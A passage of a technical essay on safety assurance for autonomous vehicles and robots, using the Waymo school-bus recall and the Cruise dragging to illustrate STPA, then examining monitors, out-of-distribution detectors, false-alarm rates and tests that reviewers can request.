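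An STPA of this case can start with two hazards: the car moves past a school bus while children may be crossing (H1), and the car blocks a vehicle that needs to get through (H2). The command to examine is "drive on from a stop".

| How the command can be unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The software withholds it | The car stays put with an ambulance stuck behind it | H2 |
| The software gives it | The car drives on while the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out | H1 |
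| The timing is wrong | The car drives on when the arm starts to fold, before the lights go off | H1 |
| It ends too soon | The car starts to pass the bus and halts beside it | H1 and H2 |

The second row describes the recalled behaviour. The car may have failed to see the lights or the arm, which a perception team would normally test for. Analysts who considered only that explanation would have missed the defect. To find it, they also need to ask what could make the car drive on when it has correctly recognised the stopped bus. Answering that requires a list of every function that can release the car from a stop, including the feature for clearing the way, which applies to school buses by design. Analysts then need to establish whether that feature overrides the function that keeps the car stopped when both apply.

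Whoever approved the August release also needed to know which functions used the predictions that were about to change, and whether any of them could now act in situations where they had not acted before. Testing the predictions and the feature for clearing the way separately might have missed this, because the new predictions may have been more accurate on average and the feature did what its designers intended.

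A system with 40 driving functions has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three, most of them uninteresting. STPA makes the search manageable by grouping functions by the commands they can issue. If six of the 40 can release the car from a stop, analysts have 15 pairs to check for that command. They could do this before a software release, but they would have to repeat it for every other command and update the list whenever the software changed.

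Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then passed it. Engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events, and the fleet received the fix between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 police or other official citations to the behaviour and reported no collisions.

In ISO 21448's terms, some situations where the car had to stop for a school bus had moved from area 1 (known and not hazardous) to area 3 (unknown and hazardous) between one software release and the next, although the buses and roads had not changed. A record that a car handles school buses safely therefore has to include the software version, and the developers need a reason to think the result still holds for later versions.

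### A fallback against an undetected person: the Cruise dragging

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from Exponent's partly redacted report and a companion report by Cruise's lawyers. The times below are relative to the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

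| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the pedestrian and a Nissan in the next lane are consistent with a collision, but it does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph, in view of the robotaxi's camera |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid contact |
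| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and records a side impact |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts it into a degraded mode, and it begins to slow |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The fallback (the action a system takes when it cannot continue safely) was the one its designers had specified for the collision the software inferred. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a crash the software either pulled the car over or kept it where it was, depending on who was involved, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact seemed. The software classified this crash as a side impact and directed the car to pull over.

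The misclassification occurred because the car's own body hid the pedestrian, who was close to the bumper, from much of the lidar, the sensor that measures distance with laser light. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. About two seconds after the car started moving again, a front wheel spun because her body was resisting the motion. The wheel slip eventually stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet. But the software treated the slip as a problem with the car's motion and never connected it with a person.

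In STPA terms, the command "pull over after a collision" is unsafe when someone may be under the car or caught on it. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts looking for explanations to consider feedback that never arrives, especially if the controller fills the gap with a default value. Here the default was, in effect, that nobody was there. Analysts should ask the designers what the software must observe before it may conclude that the space under the car is empty. Cruise's description of the rule includes no such observation.

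Analysts might not have thought to ask this question from the control structure alone, since it shows commands and feedback but not where people are. They can fill the gap by listing where a person could be relative to the vehicle, such as in front of it, underneath it, caught in a door, or between it and a parked car, and examining each command for each position. The list is short for a car but much longer for a robot arm in a kitchen.

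Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit someone should need a remote operator's permission before it moves. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then because it had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that Cruise could have kept a safety driver in the vehicle while the technology was still developing. Cruise responded with a software update and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

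The fallback could have been safe even if the software couldn't track the pedestrian through the impact. A car that loses track of a person it has just seen hit could stay still until someone checks. Some Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through an impact like this, and one description was "insane hypothetical". They had a point about tracking, but the event was less unusual for a fleet than for a single car. Cruise later estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have one every 10 to 100 weeks.

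### A fleet against its surroundings: blocked streets

Waiting for a remote operator is safe only if the car can reach one. In San Francisco in 2023, a single overloaded mobile network stopped several robotaxis at the same time, leaving them stranded in a line.

The traditional method of combining separate failure rates badly underestimates how often systems fail together when their failures share a cause. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three robotaxis on a block stalls during one hour in 1,000. If the stalls were independent, all three would stall in the same hour once in a billion hours. But if a tenth of each car's stalls come from a network overload that stops all three, they will stall together about once in 10,000 hours, which is 100,000 times as often. Each car's own record is the same in both cases, so no amount of testing one car can reveal the difference.

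The harm also depends on where the cars stop. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the San Francisco fire department's 74 reports of interference involved incidents in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district with some of the busiest emergency services in the United States. A risk estimate averaged over the whole city would understate the problem there. The counts are from 2024 or earlier and are not rates per mile, so they illustrate a kind of interaction but don't measure how common it is today.

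STPA can handle this case if analysts include the fleet operator within the system boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. The designer of a single car cannot control how many other robotaxis are in the street, but the fleet operator can. The operator also decides how many remote assistants are on duty and whether to keep cars away from a fire. With the operator inside the boundary, analysts can treat "robotaxis block a route that emergency crews need" as a system hazard and consider that someone may fail to give the command "withdraw cars from this street".

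The next step is to ask what feedback the operator would need in order to give that command in time. It would have to know where the fire is, which probably requires a connection with the city's dispatchers. It would also need a way to move a car that has lost its connection. For a fleet, perhaps the most useful question is which single event would stop many cars at once, and who could then move them. Koopman and Widen raise the possibility of an earthquake or another disaster that cuts off communications or the power to traffic signals. Such a disaster would make the cars hardest to move when emergency crews most urgently needed clear streets.

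Requiring a human's permission before a car moves would probably have prevented the Cruise dragging, but it would make stranded cars harder to clear when the network fails. A developer who analysed each incident separately could prevent dragging in a way that made stranding worse. One possible compromise is to require permission only after a suspected collision with a person, and to give emergency crews a way to move the car by hand. That design needs its own analysis, including what happens if a crew member moves the car without seeing someone underneath.

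### Causal models of the environment

STPA diagrams describe control in detail but the physical surroundings only roughly. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a more formal way to describe the surroundings.

A structural causal model gives each variable an equation that determines it from its direct causes and a random term. Engineers can draw the model as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the stranded cars, one chain would be:

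concert → network load → lost connection → stopped car → blocked street → delayed fire engine

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* proposes a model that combines such dependences with logical constraints and probabilities, in a form that a computer can check. The model covers conditions in the environment, the wider context and the system itself, and defines the circumstances in which the system can operate safely. Engineers can use it to trace a hazard back to its causes, derive safety requirements, and decide what to monitor during operation. The method is meant for any field, and its worked examples come from autonomous driving.

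Causal models add something that ordinary statistics from the fleet's logs cannot provide. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that 90% of lost connections happen in underground car parks, where a stopped car blocks nobody, and 10% happen on streets, where it blocks an important route in 30% of cases. The logs will show that a lost connection leads to a blocked route only 3% of the time:

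P(blocked | lost) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

A network overload on a busy evening, by contrast, cuts the connection of cars wherever they are. If nearly all of them are on streets, the figure will be close to 30%. Researchers write this second figure as P(blocked | do(lost)), where "do" means that something from outside sets the variable. A safety case that used the 3% figure would underestimate the effect of an overload by a factor of ten.

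A causal diagram also makes some omissions easier to question. If it has no arrow from one variable to another, its builders have claimed that the first has no direct effect on the second, and a reviewer can ask why. But missing arrows won't help a reviewer notice a variable, such as network load, that nobody put on the diagram. The illustrations show that engineers can carry out a hazard analysis this way, but a trial in which independent teams found more hazards with causal models than without them would be stronger evidence for the method.

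### Edge cases generated by AI

Developers can also use AI to propose situations that a human team might not think of. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander tested this with a simulated robot that had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room without hitting obstacles. The robot had learned to navigate by trial and error on millions of random layouts.

One language model wrote new layouts, a second criticised them, and the first revised them. The researchers then ran each layout in a simulator. If the robot succeeded in 45 or fewer of its 50 attempts, hit obstacles more than 24 times or visited too few tiles, the program prompted the model for similar layouts. Otherwise, it prompted for a new kind of layout. Everything ran on a single laptop. For comparison, the researchers generated layouts at random in two ways, one of which always included at least five obstacles. Each of the three methods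 produced 512 layouts, and the robot attempted each one 50 times.

The AI-generated layouts led to fewer successful runs and more collisions than the random ones. Dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point, for example, caused trouble. In 50 attempts at one such layout, the robot hit obstacles 89 times and ran out of time in 15 attempts. Hodge and colleagues also noticed that the robot could not tell when it was boxed in. It either kept trying until time ran out or pushed an obstacle aside. A developer could use these findings to train the robot further or to add a monitor that stops it.

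The language models' advantage may come partly from making the room more crowded. Their layouts usually had 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, the most that the rules allowed, and sometimes exceeded the limit on obstacles. Random layouts with the same number of obstacles and tiles would have been a fairer comparison. The results were also mixed, since the middle half of the AI-generated layouts ended with higher rewards than the random ones. The researchers suspect that some revisions accidentally made difficult layouts easy. They recommend using both methods, because random generation covered the room more evenly and produced one very difficult layout by chance.

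More importantly, the language models could only position the obstacles and tiles that the researchers had already put in the simulator and set the obstacles' sizes. They could not add a loose cable or a person, because the format had no way to represent either. In ISO 21448's terms, the experiment found unknown hazardous combinations of known variables. The stranded robotaxis and the caught lamp cord involve variables that may be missing altogether. A language model might suggest such variables if developers asked for them in ordinary words, but someone would then have to add them to the simulator. This experiment, which used only stationary obstacles, does not show how well that would work.

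### What to ask for when the search has no end point

None of these methods has a stopping rule that proves the search is complete. STPA has a complete set of categories for unsafe actions but incomplete lists of circumstances. ISO 21448 lets developers stop when the remaining risk is reasonable, but they can judge that only by estimating the size of a class of scenarios they have not seen. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that there is no absolute measure of coverage for scenarios meant to reveal the unknown.

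Better methods would not remove this limit. If a team records everything it examined and every hazard it found, the record will look the same whether or not a hazard remains outside what the team examined, so no one can determine from the record alone whether such a hazard exists. Developers can use operating data to estimate how much remains unseen, but only with further assumptions about how the data arose.

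A reviewer should therefore reject a claim that "all hazards have been identified" and ask for things that a developer can actually produce.

| Request | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|
| For each command that moves the vehicle, every function that can issue it and the order of precedence | The developer lists functions by team or component, and nobody has checked conflicts between them |
| For each fallback, what the system must observe before it starts and what it assumes if an observation is missing | "The sensors would detect that" |
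| For each outside service, how many vehicles would stop if it failed and how long it would take to clear them | A failure rate for one vehicle |
| For each software release, which functions use the outputs that changed and which analyses the developer repeated | Test results for the changed component only |
| A dated record of hazards found, with the method that found each one | A final list with no history |

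The dated record shows whether the search was still finding hazards when it ended. If the last month of work uncovered as many serious hazards as the first, the team stopped too early. A falling rate is better news, but it may only mean that the team had already found what its method could find. If a different method or a new group of analysts then finds several more hazards, the reviewer has good reason to doubt that the decline meant few hazards were left. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for the explanations in STPA's last step, partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. With such a structure, a reviewer can see when a team has considered missing feedback for one command but forgotten it for another.

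Regulators already ask for some of this information after something has gone wrong. In December 2025, after a media report that a Waymo car had turned across the front of a stopped school bus, the US regulator NHTSA sent the company *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked for the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant could let a car proceed despite a stopped school bus, and for the number of times each vehicle had encountered one, which is needed to calculate a violation rate. Waymo also had to describe every relevant design change since March 2020, including the reasons for it, and any that it might introduce within the next 120 days. A reviewer could ask for the same information before release, when the answers can still prevent an incident.

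Reviewers can also test the search by giving the team the design of a system that later had an accident, withholding what happened, and seeing whether the team finds the cause. This adapts the blind comparisons that Leveson and Thomas describe. The accident has to be obscure enough that nobody on the team recognises it, and success shows only that the team can find hazards similar to ones that people already understand. But if the team misses the cause, the reviewer has a concrete reason to ask for more work.

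The remaining option is to reduce how much of the world the search has to cover. Simon Burton, then director of vehicle systems safety at Bosch, recommends this in the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020). He accepts that developers will never fully understand an open environment, and advises them to start with a restricted set of scenarios in which they have high confidence and expand it as evidence accumulates. But he warns that restrictions can introduce hazards too. A car allowed to drive itself only in good light has to measure the light continuously, and if it relies on a human driver at other times, it has to hand over control more often, which is itself risky. Analysts should therefore include each new restriction in the control structure, along with the sensor meant to enforce it.

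## Test whether the system could sense a failed assumption

Developers often add a monitor, a program that raises an alarm when an assumption seems to have failed. A monitor can work only if the sensor readings change when the assumption fails. A car that is allowed to drive itself only in good light can carry a light sensor. For many assumptions, no such sensor is available. For example, a household robot may have a rule against tipping a full bottle, but its camera cannot see whether an opaque bottle is full.

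### The limit on any detector

If the camera images look the same whether the bottle is full or empty, a detector that uses only those images will raise its alarm equally often in both cases. It can do no better than chance, and more training data or a larger network will not help.

Most sensors reveal something. Let P₁ be the probability distribution of the readings when the hazard is present, and P₀ the distribution when it is absent. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₁ and P₀ give to any set of readings B:

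TV(P₀, P₁) = max over B of | P₁(B) − P₀(B) |

A detector amounts to a choice of B, the readings that set off the alarm. Its true-alarm rate is P₁(B) and its false-alarm rate is P₀(B), so

true-alarm rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P₀, P₁)

*On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) applies this standard result about statistical tests to privacy attacks. The result also covers detectors that decide partly at random, because they only average over several choices of B.

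Suppose the robot's gripper has a force sensor that gives one of three readings, with these invented probabilities:

| Reading | Empty bottle | Full bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 70% | 5% |
| Medium | 25% | 25% |
| Heavy | 5% | 70% |

An alarm on "heavy" catches 70% of full bottles and wrongly stops 5% of empty ones, a difference of 65 percentage points. An alarm on "medium" or "heavy" catches 95% and wrongly stops 30%, also a difference of 65 points. The total variation distance between the readings for full and empty bottles is 0.65, so no rule based on these readings can achieve a larger difference. Developers can trade missed hazards for false alarms, but only a new source of information will raise the 65-point limit.

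More readings can supply that information. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows, for a different detection problem, that the limit approaches 100 points exponentially fast as independent samples accumulate. Two independent readings from the gripper would raise the limit from 65 to about 81 points, but repeated camera images of the opaque bottle would leave it at zero. Gripper readings that share an error are not independent. For example, a bottle that feels heavy because it has stuck to the table will also feel heavy on the second reading.

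### A pan of wax and a bottle of rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested the problem on a real robot arm. A latent world model is a neural network that compresses sensor data into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. A classifier then labels each state as safe or unsafe. When engineers choose the variables, they can include temperature and track their uncertainty about it. In a latent world model, nobody chooses the variables, so the latent state may omit a quantity that the sensors do not show.

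Kim and colleagues distinguish estimation gaps from prediction gaps. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is already unsafe. In a prediction gap, they show the failure once it happens but give too little warning.

To produce an estimation gap, the researchers had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax reached 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials when it used a colour camera and an infrared camera, but in only three when it used the colour camera alone.

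In the test of a prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. Spilling more than five grains counted as a failure. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the model that used only the colour camera estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. When the model also used a touch sensor on the gripper, it made that mistake for only one movement.

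The researchers also looked for ways to find such gaps before deployment. One is to estimate how much of the uncertainty about safety an observation removes:

I(Y; X) / H(Y)

Here Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe", X is the observation, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and I(Y; X) is how much the observation reduces that uncertainty. A value of 0 means the observation gives no information about the label, and 1 means it fully determines the label. To estimate the value, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's encoding of each observation.

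| Observation | Wax: uncertainty removed | Wax: classifier's accuracy | Rice: uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 0.22 | 87% | 0.96 |
| Added sensor (infrared for wax, touch for rice) | 0.80 | 97% | 0.22 |
| Both | 0.85 | 98% | 0.97 |

The colour camera was 87% accurate but removed less than a quarter of the uncertainty about the wax. Its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe cases equal weight, was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

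The colour camera does well on rice because spilled rice is easy to see, so this measure does not expose a prediction gap. The researchers therefore gave each model three time steps of history and had it predict the next 16 without new observations. Both rice models were right about 98% of the time, but this average hid a difference between them. When they disagreed, the model with touch was right in 75% of cases and the colour-only model in 25%.

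The fix for the wax was to train a model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images too. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera. The limit still applied, because the colour images removed only about 0.15 of the uncertainty. The filter could not detect when the wax was about to overheat, so it lifted the pan earlier, and at more variable temperatures, than the filter with infrared. But it had learned that lifting the pan helps, whereas the original colour-only model had sometimes predicted that lifting would make the wax overheat.

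For the rice, the researchers used conformal calibration, which sets an alarm threshold from recorded failures. From 50 recorded spills, they chose thresholds that should miss about 12% of future spills if future trials resemble the recorded ones. They then ran 50 trials of each model with full bottles and 50 with empty ones.

| Sensors | Stopped the pour, full bottle | Stopped the pour, empty bottle | Difference |
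|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Colour camera and touch | 86% | 40% | 46 points |

Both robots spilled rice in 14% of the trials with full bottles, close to the target, but the robot without touch did so by refusing almost every pour. The last column is the true-alarm rate minus the false-alarm rate. With so few trials, a difference of 4 points is indistinguishable from zero, which is what the limit predicts for a camera that cannot see into the bottle.

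Kim and colleagues knew in advance that temperature and contents mattered, and they acknowledge that gaps are harder to identify in more complex environments. Their procedure is still useful to developers who suspect that a particular hidden quantity matters. They can install a better sensor during testing, find out what the ordinary sensors miss, and decide whether the product needs the better one.

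### What out-of-distribution detectors measure

Developers who do not know which quantity to suspect often turn to out-of-distribution detection, a set of methods that flag inputs unlike a model's training data. The review by Hodge and colleagues covers dozens of these methods, and the table groups the main ones by what they measure. The last column illustrates them with a driverless car approaching a water-filled hose that a fire crew has laid across a lane. The car's training data included plenty of hoses, fire engines and roads.

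| Family | What it measures | How the hose could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uncertainty | How unsure the classifier is about which known label to give | The classifier confidently labels the hose "debris" |
| Feature distance | How far the network's internal description of the input lies from those of the training data | The description resembles those of other flat objects on roads |
| Density | How probable the input is under a statistical model of the training data | Streets with fire engines and hoses are common enough in the data |
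| Reconstruction | How badly a network that has learned to compress and rebuild familiar inputs rebuilds this one | The network rebuilds the hose and the road accurately |
| Image–text matching | How closely the image matches written descriptions | Nobody wrote a description of a hose in use across a lane |
| Dynamics | How far the result of an action departs from the model's prediction | Nothing departs from the prediction until the wheels reach the hose |

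The danger comes from the relation between the hose, the lane and the fire, and each of these methods can work without representing that relation.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* why a detector can fail even with a well-chosen threshold. They trained a classifier on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used its features to flag pictures of dogs. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network had not learned to separate cats from dogs, because telling cats from aeroplanes and trucks did not require it. Its features had therefore lost a difference that was present in the pictures. The limit applies to whatever a detector receives, and processing can lower the total variation distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs but never raise it.

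The same researchers tested four larger networks that had learned to recognise a thousand kinds of object. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' features for both familiar and unfamiliar images, whereas an ordinary detector never has unfamiliar images to learn from. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. The researchers call the remaining error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might have reduced it. Keeping only the most useful features improved detection by more than ten percentage points on average. But the features that worked best for one set of unfamiliar images worked worse for others, so a developer would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar images the system would encounter.

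Detectors based on uncertainty have a different weakness, because a classifier may be unsure about a blurred picture of a familiar object and confident about an object it has never encountered. Li, Lu and colleagues found that using larger models, combining several models and training on examples of unfamiliar data did not remove this mismatch between uncertainty and unfamiliarity.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs in full generality, because they may overlap with familiar ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that learning is possible under some conditions, for example when at least a fixed distance separates the two. That may explain why detectors do well on many benchmarks. It is less reassuring about hazardous relations between objects, since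 a picture of a hose across a lane can be very close to a picture of a hose beside the lane.

Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, its neural network may become highly uncertain, although the colour is irrelevant to the task. They criticise researchers who treat "in distribution" as if it meant "safe". A detector's accuracy at separating familiar from unfamiliar data is therefore not evidence that it separates safe from dangerous situations.

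Adding context to a monitor helps only with the conditions someone has listed. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor for a car that parks itself. The monitor updates its confidence in the car's object detector based on conditions such as rain, fog, lighting and speed. This is a sensible way to watch those conditions, but the confidence score can stay high if something else makes a pedestrian hard to detect.

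*RC-NF* (2026) comes closer to monitoring relations. It models the movements of a robot and the objects it handles together, and flags combinations that would be improbable in normal work. Such a monitor might detect an object moving when it should be still. But it tracks only objects relevant to the task, so it could miss damage the robot does to anything else.

### Monitors that interpret the scene

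A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, can use general knowledge to interpret a scene. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a system built around such a model. The model receives the camera image and writes rules such as "stay away from the area around the wet-floor sign". A second program finds the sign in the image and marks the forbidden area on a map. A controller then changes the robot's movements as little as possible to keep it out of that area.

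In simulation, CORE prevented the unsafe behaviour in 28 of 30 unsafe tasks. A version that had to write its rules before seeing its surroundings prevented it in only 5. This is good evidence that a robot can handle more situations by interpreting its surroundings than by following rules written in advance.

CORE also ran on the four-legged robot in the 30 trials that Tsai and colleagues cite, which covered three safe tasks and three unsafe ones, each repeated five times. It succeeded in 26 trials. A filter that only avoided obstacles succeeded in all 15 safe trials and none of the unsafe ones. One of CORE's four failures came from the vision-language model, which wrote an overly cautious rule that blocked a safe route. The other three were errors in recognising or locating things. A better proof about the controller would not have prevented any of the four. Repeating the same task five times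 gives little evidence of how CORE would handle a different one.

Ravichandran and colleagues also derive a probabilistic guarantee that at least 90% of journeys will stay safe. But if the model misses a hazard in one image, it will probably miss it in the next, so ten images reduce the risk much less than ten independent ones would. The researchers account for this by using cautious detection rates and by reserving a third of the permitted 10% risk for situations in which the model cannot detect the hazard at all. The guarantee then holds only if such situations occur in no more than about 3% of journeys, and nobody can estimate that share from the situations in which detection worked.

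*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope et al., 2026) tests a monitor on familiar objects in unusual places. Each of its 112 scenarios, 42 of them from real incidents, has a right and a wrong response. For example, a car should stop for a hose across its lane but not for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. The monitor takes a video clip with the ending removed, predicts what the car ought to do, and compares this with what the car did.

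In a test on 235 AI-generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of the wrong responses, compared with 54% for the same model processing the whole clip in one step. Its false-alarm rate was higher, at 12% compared with 7%. In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision in each clip, the monitor caught 65 of 70 cases in which the car reacted to something harmless, but only 19 of 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard, which is usually the more dangerous error.

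*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also uses a vision-language model, but defines an anomaly as a breach of rules that the developers write into the model's instructions. This makes the monitor easier to audit, but also makes it depend on another list. These studies used fairly small models. Stronger ones will probably interpret scenes better, but they still won't be able to see the rice in the bottle.

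### Rare hazards and false alarms

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when the hazard is rare. Suppose that one scene in 10,000 is both novel and hazardous, and that a detector catches 95% of these scenes and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million scenes:

| | Number of scenes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Novel and hazardous | 100 | 95 |
| All others | 999,900 | 9,999 |

The share of alarms that are right is

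P(hazard | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Catching every hazard would raise the share of correct alarms only to 1.0%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0095%, or one false alarm per 10,500 ordinary scenes.

Test results can understate the share of alarms that would be false on the road, because test sets contain so many hazards. Nearly half of the clips that Adejumo and colleagues used showed a wrong response, and 85 of their monitor's 100 alarms were correct. If wrong responses occurred in one scene in 10,000 and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, about one alarm in 1,550 would be correct. The real figure might be better, because all the clips showed unusual scenes and a monitor may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary roads, but measuring it would require a test on those roads.

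How a developer should handle false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. If a car meets a new scene every ten seconds, a false-alarm rate of 1% means three or four false alarms an hour. That is acceptable if the car responds by checking the scene again, but not if it brakes hard in traffic. Given the figures in the table, a response that prevents the harm is worth making only if the harm is at least 105 times as bad as a needless response. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many false alarms slow the system down and lead operators to distrust it. In safety-critical uses, they still consider missed hazards more important than a good average score.

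A second check can help a great deal. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, 47% of the scenes that set off both alarms would be hazardous. Requiring both alarms would reduce the share of hazards caught from 95% to about 90%. But two programs that use the same camera are likely to make some of the same mistakes, so a second check is more useful if it uses a different sensor, or at least a different viewpoint.

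### Leave time to act

An alarm must also come early enough to act on. Tsai and colleagues distinguish protection validity from protection viability. Validity means that the robot's current safety rules still express what safety requires, given the situation and what has happened so far. Viability means that the robot still has a justified way to obey them. If a car recognises the hose only when it is too close to stop, its rule against crossing hoses is valid but no longer viable.

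Viability sets a deadline:

time to sense + time to decide + time to respond < time until harm

The robot's version of CORE's vision-language model takes about 4.1 seconds per image on a data-centre chip. A robot walking at one metre per second covers about four metres in that time, the same as the initial safe distance that the researchers assume in their guarantee. A smaller model takes 2.2 seconds, but it correctly identified unsafe areas in 67% of test images, compared with 85% for the larger one. CORE sometimes failed in simulation because the model wrote the right rule too late.

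The monitor for driving scenes took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip in the variant with marked decision times. A car at 50 km/h travels about 650 metres in that time. Such a monitor would be too slow to stop the car, but it could review recordings overnight.

Slow reasoning can still protect a robot if the hazard would come from the robot's own action. The robot can wait 47 seconds before it moves a lamp whose cord may have caught on a pitcher, but it can't wait when a child runs towards it. Tsai and colleagues suggest letting a slow model interpret the scene while a faster controller handles immediate dangers. The controller needs a cautious rule to follow until the interpretation is ready.

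The response time also depends on the load. A robot carrying water needs longer to stop without spilling it, so an alarm that comes early enough when the container is empty may come too late when it is full. A robot that cannot tell whether the container is full should assume that it is.

If the robot has time, it can check again, but it should choose a check that could change its decision. Moving the camera may reveal what is behind an object, and a gentle lift may show whether a bottle is full. Another picture from the same position will add little. The check must also be safe, which rules out tugging hard on a cord to see what moves.

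Sometimes the missing information is about the past. Tsai and colleagues imagine a robot that wipes up paint with a dark cloth, starts to rinse the cloth and is interrupted. Later, someone asks it to wipe a light-coloured chair. The folded cloth looks the same whether or not it still holds paint, so the robot cannot tell whether it is clean from the current image or from a record that rinsing started. The restriction on using the cloth should remain until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean.

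Asking a person helps when the person knows or can find out something that the sensors do not show. For example, the owner may remember filling the bottle. Even an experienced remote operator has the same limit as a detector if they see only the robot's camera image. The system also has to wait for the answer, which the Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian did not do.

Tsai and colleagues apply the open-world assumption to a single decision. If the robot can't resolve the question by looking again or asking a person, they would have it choose an action that is safe in every remaining case or postpone the task.

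### Tests a reviewer can demand

The most direct test is the paired test that Tsai and colleagues propose for the lamp. For the bottle, testers would change only whether it contains rice and compare how often the system intervenes with and without it. The difference between the two intervention rates is the true-alarm rate minus the false-alarm rate for that relation, so a reviewer can check it against a claim that the system can sense the hazard.

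A reviewer can ask for the following tests, several of which adapt proposals by Tsai and colleagues.

| Test | What the testers vary | Result that should worry a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Paired scenes | Only the hidden relation | The system intervenes equally often in both versions |
| Paired histories | What happened earlier, with the same final scene | The system lifts a restriction because a log entry says "done" |
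| Sensor check | Nothing; a classifier that has learned from the correct answers tries to tell the recorded readings apart | The classifier does no better than chance |
| Harmless novelty | Something irrelevant, such as the colour of the ceiling | The system stops work |
| Late hazard | When the hazard appears, and the load, speed or grip | The alarm sounds, but no safe response remains |
| Ordinary operation | Nothing; the monitor runs through weeks of normal use | The developer reports accuracy but not false alarms per hour |

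The sensor check helps explain a failure in the paired scenes. If a classifier trained on the correct answers can tell the readings apart, the readings contain the necessary information and the developer should improve the monitor. If it cannot, the sensors are probably inadequate, although a better classifier might still find a difference.

Testers have to keep accidental clues out of the pairs. If they always film the full bottles in the afternoon, the monitor may learn to recognise afternoon light. They should randomise the order and keep some relations and rooms away from the developers until the final test. They should also report missed hazards separately from needless interventions, because a single accuracy figure would have hidden how often the driving monitor missed hazards.

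To measure the difference to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, testers may need about 770 independent scenes of each kind. Fifty of each can reveal a large difference, such as the touch sensor's 46 points, but cannot establish a small one. Simulation makes it practical to run hundreds of trials, provided that the simulated sensors miss the same things as the real ones. For example, a simulator may store an object's exact temperature, which the robot's camera would never show.

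If the system intervenes equally often in both versions and the sensor check also fails, the developer should stop trying to improve the algorithm. The remaining options are to add a sensor, have someone inspect the scene, or allow only actions that are safe in both versions, such as carrying a bottle upright when the robot cannot tell whether it is full.

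## Work out how much confidence operating experience supports

The best argument for judging an autonomous system by its results is that crash statistics include injuries from hazards that the engineers didn't list and the car's sensors can't detect. Nobody has to anticipate an overloaded phone network or a conflict between two software functions. A crash rate includes the effects of every interaction that has caused a crash, in proportion to how often each occurred on the road.

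### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

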